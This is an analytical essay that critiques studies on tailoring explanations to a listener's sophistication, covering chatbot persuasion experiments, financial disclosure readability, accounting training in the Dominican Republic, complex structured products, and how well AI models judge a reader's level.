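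The estimate of 22.92 is just under that range, and its uncertainty extends well into the range. But the chatbot in Study 1 spoke plainly to everyone. If plain speech put off the more sophisticated people, the gap already includes a penalty for speaking below their level, and the true D is smaller than 22.92. A smaller D would leave more of the published loss intact and make a crossover less likely. So Study 3 gives some support to the idea that explanations shouldn't be below the listener's level, but hardly any to the idea that they shouldn't be above it.

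Ross and colleagues could improve on these guesses with the data they already have. They could compare the matched chatbot with the above-level one among people at steps one to three, and with the below-level one among people at steps five to seven. These comparisons would be fair, though the groups would be small.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their protocol and main analyses for the three studies on the public registry AsPredicted (numbers 241531, 268220 and 268222). This protects against choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it doesn't help when the design itself makes the groups differ.

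### Missing participants and missing words

The filter requiring three relevant messages is an even bigger worry in Study 3 than in Study 2. After all exclusions, the analysis kept 44 percent of the matched group, 71 percent of the above-level group and 80 percent of the below-level group. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers count everyone they assigned, and the high rate of exclusions in the matched group may be related to the chatbot they got.

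We don't know which way this filter biases the result. Some people may have stopped writing because they were bored or unconvinced, and removing them would have made the matched chatbot look better than it was. Others may have stopped because they quickly agreed, and removing them would have made it look worse.

If nobody removed by the filter had changed their belief, the average falls would be about 25 points for the matched chatbot, 22 for the below-level one and 49 for the above-level one, and matching would have almost no advantage over talking down. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, since people's ratings drift down by about 10 points even when they do nothing. But the published loss of 28.65 points depends on people whose final ratings the analysis left out.

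The matched group's low numbers are also unexplained. The correcting chatbot in Study 2 had very similar instructions, and 78 percent of the people who reached the filter passed it, compared with 45 percent in the matched group of Study 3.

Another problem is that the below-level chatbot's prompt banned "stocks", "bonds", "investment", "market" and all other financial terms. It's hard to explain why a well-run company can be a bad stock to buy without the word "stock", or at least without the idea of a price that already reflects how good the company is. So the below-level chatbot may have failed because its arguments were worse, not because people thought it was talking down to them. The earlier experiment with strong and weak arguments about the environment fits this explanation, since knowledgeable readers responded mainly to the quality of the evidence.

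Both mismatched chatbots also had instructions to make the mismatch "obvious" and "jarring". This is a sensible way to test whether mismatches matter at all, but it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. A real adviser who misjudges a client's level will be only slightly off and won't be trying to make the mismatch obvious. People who got the below-level chatbot may have felt mocked.

Studies 1 and 2 suggest that moderately plain language does no such harm. Beliefs fell by about 59 points in Study 2, where the chatbot used simple language with everyone, and by 54 in Study 3 when the chatbot adjusted its language to each person. In Study 1, even people who called themselves above average moved by about 41 points in response to plain language, compared with 26 for the below-level group in Study 3.

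These comparisons are between separate studies, so they are weaker than comparisons within one study. The Study 3 chatbot also wrote slightly shorter replies. But all three studies recruited people in the same way, used the same model and drew on the same ten misconceptions. Tailoring replies to seven levels seems to have gained nothing over writing them all at a level an average adult can follow. Similarly, in the charity adverts, the gain from matching shrank once the researchers added a neutral version. Study 3 should have included a fourth chatbot that spoke plainly to everyone.

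Participants rated their own sophistication. If many overrated themselves, the matched chatbot's explanations were often above their level, which would help explain why its results were so close to the above-level chatbot's.

### Does lost credibility cause lost persuasion?

Ross and colleagues think the below-level chatbot failed because people judged it less competent and so discounted what it said. Their main evidence for a link between credibility and belief is a mediation analysis from Study 1, which estimates how much of the effect of sophistication runs through credibility. Each step up the sophistication scale was associated with a drop of 0.176 points in the chatbot's rated credibility, and each point of credibility was associated with 12.15 more points of correction. The product is about 2.1 points less correction per step, close to the bootstrapped estimate of 2.01, which is roughly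 a third of the total effect of 6.31.

People rated the chatbot after the conversation and after rating their belief for the second time. Someone who has just changed her mind is likely to call the chatbot convincing. The credibility score included an item about how convincing it was, which is close to asking whether it had persuaded her. The correlation of 12.15 points could therefore arise because changes in belief affected credibility ratings, rather than the reverse. Study 3 has the same weakness, since its credibility ratings also came last.

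Testing whether credibility causes belief change requires altering credibility before the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the view most academic economists hold.

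Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen and a quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Half of this group also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

With no warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 percent less (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). After the milder partisan warning it fell by 23 percent less than with no warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4 percent reversed their view with no warning, compared with 22.1 percent after the strongest one.

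This time the evidence clearly shows that credibility affects belief change. But nearly three quarters of the belief change remained even after an open accusation of bias, with photographs, so people seem to respond mostly to what the chatbot says.

The comparison with Study 3 is only approximate, because the warnings attacked the chatbot's neutrality, which belongs with honesty and goodwill, while childish language makes a chatbot seem less competent. The sizes are still worth comparing. Below-level arguments reduced the matched chatbot's effect by 53 percent as published, or by about 40 percent using the estimate above for more sophisticated people. Either seeming ignorant does more damage than seeming partisan, or lost credibility explains only part of the reduction and the banned vocabulary explains the rest. The second explanation seems likelier, because the warning experiment changed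 only the source, while the below-level prompt also changed the arguments.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found in their transcripts that people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. If the below-level chatbot in Study 3 annoyed people in a similar way, more of them would have sent the three relevant messages needed to stay in the analysis, while contented people in the matched group stopped early. That would explain the lopsided numbers, and this filter would have made matching look worse than it was. This is a guess, but researchers could check it against the Study 3 transcripts.

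The effect of the warnings did not depend on how much people said they knew about the topic. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the chatbot was instructed to use "short paragraphs and simple language" with everyone, so the experiment did not test whether difficulty matters.

Results from other experiments differ on how much it matters who people think is making a chatbot's arguments. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label, although the chatbot used the same prompt in both groups.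 People saw the supposed human as more neutral, and that difference statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap. But the researchers measured neutrality after the debate, so the same doubt applies as in Study 1. They also removed 87 people who suspected that the human was a chatbot, which filtered only the human-label group.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar comparison on conspiracy theories in general and found no difference. In an interview for PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin took this to mean that people respond to the content rather than the label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have since become warier of AI, or that the source matters more when the subject is their own health. If the second explanation is right, credibility would matter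 for financial advice too, because money is also personal.

The closest test with money had the opposite result. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. For the amount each person had decided to invest, one fund was always worth more at the end, whatever the index did. Participants kept what they earned. Without advice, 64 percent picked the better fund. This rose to 87 percent with a chatbot instructed to recommend the better fund and fell to 34 percent with one instructed to recommend the worse fund.

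In another version, people learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's payment depended on which fund they chose. The researchers expected this to make people suspicious. But the choices of people steered to the better fund and people steered to the worse one differed by 54.8 percentage points, compared with 52.8 without the disclosure. Each version had around 600 investors, enough to detect a large effect.

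Credibility may still matter, because Greubel and colleagues didn't measure whether the disclosure made the chatbot less credible. The disclosure didn't identify which fund the bank preferred, so people may have ignored it. It is also a much milder hint of bias than a photograph of Altman with a political opponent. DiGiuseppe and Robison did check their warnings, and found that they led more people to think ChatGPT was biased against their own party.

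In the fund experiment, human advisers' messages were somewhat easier to read than the chatbot's, yet the chatbot was more persuasive, and differences in readability and other measures of style didn't explain its advantage. Among people who had invested larger amounts, who also tended to score higher on financial literacy, 88 percent chose the better fund without advice, but about 48 percent did when a chatbot recommended the worse one. Some of them probably chose correctly just by picking the fund with the lower management fee. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledgeable people discount any chatbot that doesn't explain things at their level.

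### Giving every listener every message

To settle whether matching works, researchers could test each person's financial knowledge and sort people into, say, three levels. Within each level, they would randomly give each person a simple, middling or complex version of the same correction. This would make nine groups, covering every combination of listener level and message complexity.

| Listeners | Simple | Middling | Complex |
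|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | matched | one step above | two steps above |
| Intermediates | one step below | matched | one step above |
| Experts | two steps below | one step below | matched |

Every comparison would then be between people at the same level, and a crossover would support the matching claim. The middle column would show whether one moderately difficult version works as well as tailoring, a comparison missing from Study 3. It would also show whether a mismatch of one level makes an explanation less effective.

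Such a study would need many more people than Study 3 had. The standard errors in Study 3 imply that individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of roughly 55 points, which is large compared with the differences of interest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, each needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times 55^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. A difference of 15 points takes about 210 people in each group, or 1,900 for all nine. A difference of 10 points takes about 470 in each group, or more than 4,200 altogether. Adjusting for starting beliefs would reduce these numbers a little. The researchers would also have to look for experts deliberately, since a general panel contains few.

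The versions should contain the same facts and reasons, so that only the difficulty changes. This is easy when varying the wording but harder when varying the ideas, because some arguments can't be made without advanced concepts. One solution is to run two experiments. In the first, the chatbot would make the same argument in either plain or technical words. In the second, it would always use plain words but either include or leave out the more advanced reasons. Together, the experiments would show whether experts object to the plain words or to the missing reasons.

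Participants should also take a short comprehension test and rate the chatbot's competence and honesty separately before giving their final opinion on the misconception. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a chatbot, even those who send one message and leave.

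## Evidence from investors, company reports and financial education

People who give up a misconception on a questionnaire haven't yet bought or sold anything. What happens to their money depends partly on company reports, bookkeeping classes and sales brochures. These usually address many people at once, so they have to use one level of difficulty, which will suit some people better than others.

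### Company reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission wants companies to report in plain English. In *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability*, Rennekamp (2012) found in an experiment that small investors given more readable reports raised their valuation of the company more when the news was good and cut it more when the news was bad.

Plain writing made investors react more strongly to the news without making the company look better overall. The usual explanation is processing fluency, but someone who simply understood the report better would also react more strongly to its contents. The result concerns small investors, so it doesn't show whether analysts react the same way.

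It does give managers with bad news a reason to write badly. The experiments by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in *Disclosure Readability and the Sensitivity of Investors' Valuation Judgments to Outside Information* suggest that this tactic has a limit, because outside information may have more influence on investors' valuations when a company's own report is hard to read. If a firm hides a fall in sales in long sentences, its investors may rely instead on a newspaper that puts the fall in the headline. The researchers also see the opposite danger, that investors rely too much on a readable report and discount other sources. This overreliance looks a lot like the easiness effect.

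A hard-to-read report isn't proof that managers are hiding something. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that complexity doesn't steadily rise or fall with a company's performance. In their model, managers write for investors of mixed sophistication and may use complexity either to inform or to obscure. A bank that owns complicated contracts, for example, may need a complicated report to describe them properly. An analyst can use the extra detail, but a beginner may get less from it than from a short report.

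### Summaries at two levels

An AI system can get around this problem by writing a separate version for each kind of reader. Alex Kim, Eric So (also one of the MIT chatbot researchers) and colleagues tried this in 2024 with earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, they sorted participants into sophisticated and unsophisticated groups. Each participant then got either the raw transcripts or GPT-4o summaries written for one of two audiences: people with little financial knowledge, or people with college-level knowledge and some investing experience. The participants read about two similar, unnamed companies and predicted whether each one's earnings would rise the next year.

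Matched summaries improved the accuracy of these forecasts by 18 percent for sophisticated participants and 7 percent for unsophisticated ones, compared with the raw transcripts. This comparison may overstate the benefit of matching, because earnings calls are long and almost any competent summary might beat a transcript. It also does not show whether either group would have done worse with the other group's summary.

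The scoring may also exaggerate what people learned. Muhn (2024), in *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, registered what appears to be the same experiment, with 600 people planned for each of the three conditions. Participants answer on a scale from −5 (earnings will fall) to 5 (earnings will rise), and the score is

$$\text{Accuracy} = -\left|\,I - \left(\frac{a}{10} + 0.5\right)\right|$$

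where a is the answer and I is 1 if earnings rose and 0 if they didn't. Someone who answers 3 has an error of 0.2 if earnings rise and 0.8 if they fall.

This formula rewards bold answers. Suppose an investor's hunches are right 60 percent of the time. If she answers cautiously, one step from the middle in the direction of her hunch, her average error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she always goes to the end of the scale, her error falls to 0.40, a drop of 17 percent, although she knows nothing new. For someone who is right 54 percent of the time, the same switch cuts the error by about 7 percent.

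Those figures happen to be close to the published gains, but the example is extreme, since few people would jump to the end of the scale. It is still relevant because Rennekamp's investors did react more strongly to readable text. The researchers could check how much of the gain comes from bolder answers by counting how often each group got the direction right.

### Rules of thumb against full training

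A bookkeeping lesson is useful only if the learner applies it for months. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) worked with ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends mainly to low-income people and small businesses. They randomly assigned 402 of its clients to a standard accounting course, 404 to a course of simple rules and 387 to no course. Nine out of ten participants were women, about a third had finished high school, and they typically ran small shops, beauty salons or food businesses.

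Both courses met for three hours a week. The accounting course lasted six weeks and taught daily record-keeping, monthly reports, inventory and the calculation of profits. The rule-of-thumb course lasted five weeks. Its central rule was to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month the owner could count the money in the business drawer to see her profit.

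The researchers surveyed people again at least a year after the training. The table gives the control group's level and each course's effect in percentage points, among people who still had a business.

| Outcome | No course | Accounting | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps business and personal cash separate | 71% | 0 | +8 |
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 |
| Keeps separate business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 | +12 |
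| Makes at least one reporting error | 50% | −4 | −9 |

All four changes from the rule-of-thumb course are statistically significant, and none of those from the accounting course are. The rule-of-thumb course got more people to keep accounts than the accounting course did, even though it taught less accounting. A reporting error is an answer that contradicts another one, such as higher sales in a bad week than in a good week. These errors are a useful check on clients' claims that they keep records, because consistent numbers are harder to fake.

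The evidence that the simple course worked better than the accounting course is weaker than the evidence that it worked better than no course. The difference between the two courses is clear for separating cash (p = 0.014) but not for reporting errors (p = 0.161).

The simpler course may have worked better because it left more time to repeat each point, so Drexler and colleagues sent trainers to visit half of the people in each course and review the material. The visits brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the simplicity itself made the difference. But the courses also asked people to do different things. An owner can follow the two-drawer rule without understanding why it works, so part of its advantage may be that it is easy to do rather than easy to understand.

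### Did better-educated owners need the harder course?

Drexler and colleagues also split people by skill, counting anyone who had finished high school or had earlier financial training as high-skilled. The results for reporting errors look like the crossover that the matching claim predicts. The figures are changes in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Clients | Rules of thumb | Accounting |
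|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | −10 | +2 |
| High-skilled | −6 | −12 |

Low-skilled people did 12 points better with the simple course (p = 0.016). High-skilled people did about 7 points better with the accounting course, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.268). The effect of the simple course relative to the accounting course therefore differed by about 19 points between the two groups. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 8 points for this difference, so it is probably not just chance.

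The other outcomes don't cross over. On an index of good business practices, the simple course had the larger effect in both groups. On an index of revenue, it did better among low-skilled people, and the two courses were about equal among high-skilled ones. One crossover among several outcomes is weak evidence for matching. When the researchers grouped people by how well they ran their businesses at the start, even the best-run quarter did slightly better with the simple course. The study also covers only the lower part of the sophistication scale, since a high-school graduate with a beauty salon is much less financially sophisticated than a fund analyst.

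The accounting course may have harmed the owners least prepared for it. In the worst-run quarter of businesses, it raised the share of people making reporting errors by 15 percentage points, a marginally significant effect, and lowered reported sales in bad weeks by 2,520 pesos (about 70 dollars). Drexler and colleagues suggest that these owners may have wasted time on techniques they couldn't master, or that the course may have made them more realistic about their sales. The rise in errors fits the first explanation better, but the researchers couldn't rule out either.

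This differs from the MIT chatbot study, where talk far above people's level did no visible harm. One possible reason is that a listener can adopt a belief on an expert's word, but she has to understand an explanation to apply it herself, for example when keeping her books.

Wanting to learn seemed to matter too. The accounting course improved practices by 0.16 on the index among people who had said beforehand that they wanted accounting or finance training, but by only 0.01 among the others. The rule-of-thumb course helped both groups by similar amounts.

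### Products above the buyer's level

Drexler and colleagues wanted their clients to understand the material. A seller may earn more if the buyer doesn't understand the product.

Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied retail structured products, which are investments whose payout follows a formula fixed in advance. The French bank Crédit Agricole launched one of them, Jayanne 4, in 2007 and raised more than 2 billion euros. Buyers would get their money back after eight years, plus the larger of two gains. The first was 5 percent for each of the first three years and for every later year in which the worst of four share indices was no lower than at the start. The second was the average performance of the four indices, measured every six months.

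The condition depends on the worst of the four indices, but a buyer could easily read the terms as "5 percent a year unless the stock market falls". If each index had an independent 70 percent chance of being above its starting level, the chance of all four being above theirs would be 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. Share indices tend to move together, so the true chance is higher, but the buyer would need some probability theory and market data to estimate it. The product matured in 2015 and paid a total gain of 16 percent, or 1.8 percent a year.

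Célérier and Vallée ran a text-analysis program over the payout descriptions of 53,541 such products, sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. The program counted the features in each formula and the "if" and "otherwise" scenarios, and measured the length of the description. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period.

They then estimated what 141 products that tracked the same European share index cost the buyer, by comparing the selling price with what a bank would have to pay to hedge the promised payout. The difference, together with the disclosed fees, averaged 1.4 percent of the investment a year, or nearly 6 percent over the typical life of 4.2 years. More complex products had higher markups and lower returns afterwards. They also had higher headline rates, meaning the advertised yearly return in the best case, and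 more often exposed buyers to a complete loss. Savings banks, which mainly serve low-income households, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

Fixeo, a three-year product that Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, shows how complexity can benefit the seller. If a European share index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended early and paid 112 percent of the investment. Otherwise, the payout after three years depended on the index.

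| Index after three years, as a share of its starting level | Payout per 100 euros |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 124 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 59% | 59 |
| 30% | 30 |

The buyer is in effect insuring the bank against a crash, and the attractive rate is partly her payment for doing so. To know whether 8 percent a year is enough, she has to estimate how likely the index is to fall by more than 40 percent. She probably can't, so the bank can pay her less than a fair price and keep the difference. Products with different formulas are also hard to compare, which weakens the pressure on the bank to offer her a better deal.

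The marketing, meanwhile, was easy to follow. French banks gave these products names such as "Elixir" and "Serenity", and some names included the headline rate. But the products were far too complex for the buyers, and the claim about matching an explanation to the listener concerns only the pitch. A salesman who explains the best case in words that suit his client perfectly may just make her comfortable buying something she can't evaluate.

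Célérier and Vallée didn't survey the buyers, so they infer how sophisticated the customers were from the type of bank. Their results are correlations, and complex products might exist because households want unusual combinations of risk and return. They answer that this wouldn't explain why complex products earn the banks more, or why complexity rises when interest rates are low and a high headline rate is most tempting. Their answer seems persuasive, but complexity doesn't always have to hurt the buyer. Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2024) describes other work by Célérier showing that products with uneven payouts can encourage households to take more risk, which could be good for someone who would otherwise leave all her savings in a deposit account.

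Regulators have found it hard to control complexity. European rules from 2007 required sellers to test whether complex products were appropriate for a client, but most structured products escaped the tests because their legal format counted as "non-complex". Célérier and Vallée think the same rules may have given banks more reason to hide their profit inside the formula, because they forced banks to disclose their fees. France later allowed at most three features in the formulas of products that put the buyer's capital at risk, and Norway banned sales to ordinary investors.

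Sellers can also profit from explanations that are too easy. *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Inequality*, by Puri and Veldkamp, proposes a model in which information providers maximise profit by fitting the complexity of their content to each customer's ability. Less able customers get content that does less to improve their thinking, so the gap between them and more able customers grows. The supporting data are anecdotal, but the model suggests that beginners who only hear explanations at their own level may not progress, a harm that a test of persuasion would miss.

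### Confidence, knowledge, choices and gain

An explanation can change how much a listener relies on its source, what she knows, what she does and how well off she ends up. One of these can change without the others. Investors who rely more on a readable report have more confidence in it, but that helps them only if the report is honest. The Dominican shopkeepers who adopted the two-drawer rule made better choices, perhaps without knowing much more about accounting.

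Gain is the hardest of the four to establish. MIT News cites a TechCrunch report that investors who used GPT-4o's summaries earned higher returns, but the participants were dividing a hypothetical 1,000 dollars between two shares and cash. In the Dominican trial, the rule-of-thumb course raised sales in bad weeks by 979 pesos, about 19 percent of the control group's average. But the effect was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when the researchers did not adjust for sales before the course. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from competitors, since businesses near many trained owners in the same trade sold slightly less.

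Célérier and Vallée note that most buyers of structured products hold them to maturity, which can take up to ten years, and usually learn only then how the products performed. Before then, a buyer has little reason to lose confidence in the bank that sold her the product, and she may well have bought another one.

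## How well people and AI systems judge a listener's level

Drexler and colleagues could sort the Dominican shopkeepers by schooling after the trial, but an adviser has to judge a listener's level before choosing his words, and then write at the level he intends. People and AI systems often get one or both wrong.

### Why experts misjudge what others know

People usually guess what a stranger knows by starting from what they know themselves. Wittwer (2005), in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, describes the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's model of this process. Speakers take their own knowledge and remove whatever seems specialised to estimate what people in general know. They then adjust that estimate to the listener, using clues such as the listener's job, and keep correcting it as the listener responds.

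Experts have to adjust their explanations the most. An analyst who has said "volatility" every day for fifteen years may no longer notice that it is a technical word, so he doesn't replace it. Psychologists call this the curse of expertise, or the curse of knowledge. Wittwer describes an experiment by Hinds in which people with long experience of mobile phones underestimated how long novices would take to finish an unfamiliar task on one. Teaching experience doesn't seem to eliminate the problem. In other studies, tutors overestimated how completely their students understood biology, and high-school teachers with advanced training in mathematics overestimated how easily beginners understand algebraic symbols.

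Experts sometimes underestimate what laypeople know. In one study, computer experts guessed too low when estimating how many laypeople would know terms that most of them did know. So an adviser might explain inflation at length to a client who reads about it every week, and then mention a bond's "duration" (roughly, how much its price reacts to interest rates) as if everyone knew the word.

An adviser could ask a client what they know, but advisers often don't. Alty and Coombs (1981), whose work Wittwer also reviews, analysed conversations at computer help desks and found that the advisers rarely tried to find out what clients knew or whether they were following. Checking is harder in writing, because the adviser can't see whether the client looks puzzled and both people have to type more for every question.

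### Showing advisers what the listener knows

Wittwer tested whether advisers adapt when they don't have to guess the listener's level. He paired 60 computer science students, who acted as advisers, with 60 laypeople who studied psychology or the humanities. Partners sat in separate rooms and exchanged written messages. Each layperson sent the same six questions, such as what an FTP server is, or why a printer prints only one part of a web page. Before and after the exchange, the laypeople wrote their own answers to the questions, and raters scored each answer from 0 to 3.

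Some advisers saw a panel showing the layperson's results on tests of computer and internet knowledge and how well she understood two terms that mattered for the question. Others saw a panel with someone else's results, drawn at random, and the rest saw no panel. If a panel helps only by reminding advisers that they are writing for a layperson, the wrong person's results should help as much as the right ones.

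| | Correct results | No panel | Someone else's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in answer score | 1.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Follow-up questions per layperson | 2.15 | 4.35 | 4.70 |

The reminder alone had no effect. Laypeople learned most, and asked half as many follow-up questions, when the adviser had correct information about them. The gain in learning is less certain than the drop in questions, because that group happened to start with slightly lower scores and had more room to improve. Their final answers averaged 1.97, against 1.66 for the group without a panel, a difference that could be due to chance.

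It isn't clear how the advisers used the information. They wrote somewhat longer explanations for people who knew less (a correlation of −0.32), but Wittwer found no substantial link between a layperson's level and the number of technical terms or examples they used.

### Aiming too high and aiming too low

In a second experiment, with 45 new pairs, Wittwer gave some advisers false test results for the laypeople. All the laypeople had a middling level, answering between 5 and 8 of 12 questions correctly on each of two tests. A third of the advisers saw the true results. The others saw results that he had moved two steps up or two steps down on a six-step scale. The gain in the table is out of 18 points.

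| | True level shown | Level shown too high | Level shown too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in answer score | 8.47 | 6.23 | 6.37 |
| Questions about what the adviser meant | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| Questions asking for more information | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Technical terms in the explanations | 15.6 | 19.9 | 11.1 |

The advisers evidently relied on the panel, since they used more technical terms with people who seemed to know more. Laypeople whose knowledge was overestimated mostly asked what the adviser had meant. Those whose knowledge was underestimated more often asked about something he had left out, although that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). Both groups learned about a quarter less than the laypeople whose adviser saw their true level.

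Wittwer concluded that the two mistakes do similar harm. The evidence that misjudging a listener does harm is reasonable (p = 0.03 for both mistakes taken together), but the evidence that the two mistakes are equally harmful is weak. With about 15 pairs in each group, the true difference between them could be about two points in either direction, as large as the whole loss from being misjudged.

Still, Wittwer's result looks quite different from that of the MIT chatbot study, where arguments below people's level lost much of their effect but the researchers detected no loss for arguments above it. Wittwer's comparison is fairer because everyone in it had a similar level, so the make-up of the groups can't explain the result. His two-step mistakes were also milder than the mismatches produced by a chatbot instructed to be jarring.

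The most likely reason for the difference, though, is the one suggested for the Dominican accounting course. Wittwer's laypeople had to write the answers themselves afterwards, so trusting the expert wasn't enough.

If that is right, the most common mistake, overestimating listeners and talking above them, is also the hardest for experts to notice. If a listener agrees anyway, the expert gets no sign that the listener learned less than she could have.

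### Guidance that stops helping

Research on teaching has a well-tested finding about matching, called the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that strong guidance reduces the load on a novice's working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) but may not help more knowledgeable learners, and may even hold them back. Someone learning to value a bond needs to see every step, or she will use up her attention working out what to do next. Someone who has valued a hundred bonds already knows the steps, so reading them again takes attention she could give to something new, and may bore her.

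Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse, by 0.428. This pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

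This is a real crossover, which has mostly not appeared in the persuasion experiments. But it concerns how much guidance learners get rather than how difficult the language is. A lesson can spell out every step in technical terms, or use plain language and leave the learner to explore. The crossover also concerns what people learn, not what they believe.

The two figures allow a rough estimate of how well a teacher has to judge learners before tailoring is worth the trouble. Suppose he could give everyone high support, or could try to spot the advanced learners and give them low support. Let a be the chance that he judges any one learner correctly, and let q be the share of learners who are advanced. Compared with high support for everyone, tailoring changes average learning by

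$$0.428\,q\,a - 0.505\,(1-q)(1-a)$$

standard deviations. The first term is the gain from advanced learners he spots, and the second is the loss from novices he mistakes for advanced ones. If half the learners are advanced, he comes out ahead once he is right more than 54 percent of the time. If only a fifth are, he has to be right about 83 percent of the time. So a speaker whose audience is mostly beginners should treat everyone as a beginner unless he is a good judge. The estimate treats learners as either novices or experts, when most people are somewhere in between and a mistake about them probably costs less.

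### Whether AI systems can write for a chosen level

An AI system can write several versions of an explanation, but they may not suit their intended readers. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended reader judged which level each explanation suited, for 400 questions. Their judgement matched the intended level about 50 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. They placed most of the explanations at high-school level.

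For 40 of the questions, Joshi and colleagues also collected explanations from the web themselves, and 79 percent of those matched the intended audience. They call this the work of laypeople because they weren't experts in the subjects. But they took elementary explanations from a forum for simple answers and graduate ones from journals and research papers, so the comparison is partly between GPT-4 writing for an audience and people finding text already written for that audience.

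The measured reading levels also overlapped. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher is easier, GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary readers, 45.5 for high-school readers and 34.7 for graduates, but scores within each level varied by about 14 points either way. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random elementary explanation is easier than a random high-school one only about two times in three. Most scores fell between high-school and college difficulty, whoever the intended reader was.

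In a second study, people at each level of education read explanations and said whether they had learned a new idea that connected with something they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had judged to be at the intended level. Even then, physics graduates got an informative explanation at their own level for just 19 percent of the questions. Physicists may already know the answers to questions such as why the sky is blue, but explanations from the web did better than GPT-4's with every group.

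Later models write versions that differ more from one another, though not reliably. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had several models from 2025 answer 98 scientific questions at five levels each. They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words. The table shows how often jargon rose at all four steps from the easiest version to the hardest, for two sets of intended readers.

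| Model | College student to senior researcher | Child to expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 46% | 80% |

On another measure, GPT-5.1 scored about 51 percent. If each step were a coin toss, all four would go the right way only about 6 percent of the time, so Panigrahi and August are too harsh in calling this score close to chance. Most of the failures also came at the upper steps, and it's not obvious that a senior researcher needs more jargon than a postdoctoral one. Between the first two levels, college student and junior doctoral student, every model increased its jargon in at least 88 percent of cases. The models most dependably wrote more for more advanced readers. Newer models have come out since, so these figures are probably out of date.

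For financial advice, the useful distinction is probably between someone who has never bought a share and someone who manages a fund, which is closer to "child to expert" than to the finer scale. The better of these models could probably make that distinction, at least in vocabulary.

### Whether AI systems can tell who is asking

AI systems may also suffer from the curse of knowledge. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and compared the exam questions they got wrong with the ones people got wrong. In one subject area, over 90 percent of the models solved about a third of the questions that people found hardest. Telling a model to act like a weaker student didn't help much, because it still answered correctly. The models' direct estimates of difficulty were closer to human results than their own mistakes were.

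*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found that AI models could not yet estimate the difficulty of medical exam questions well enough to replace testing them on people. It also describes earlier work in which models that were weaker at mathematics imitated real students better than stronger ones did. If this holds generally, more capable models won't automatically get better at judging what beginners find hard.

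Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied about 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. Another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, rated each user's expertise from the user's messages and separately judged, from the replies alone, how expert a reader they seemed to be written for. The replies seemed to assume more expertise than the user had in 57.4 percent of conversations, and less in 4.2 percent.

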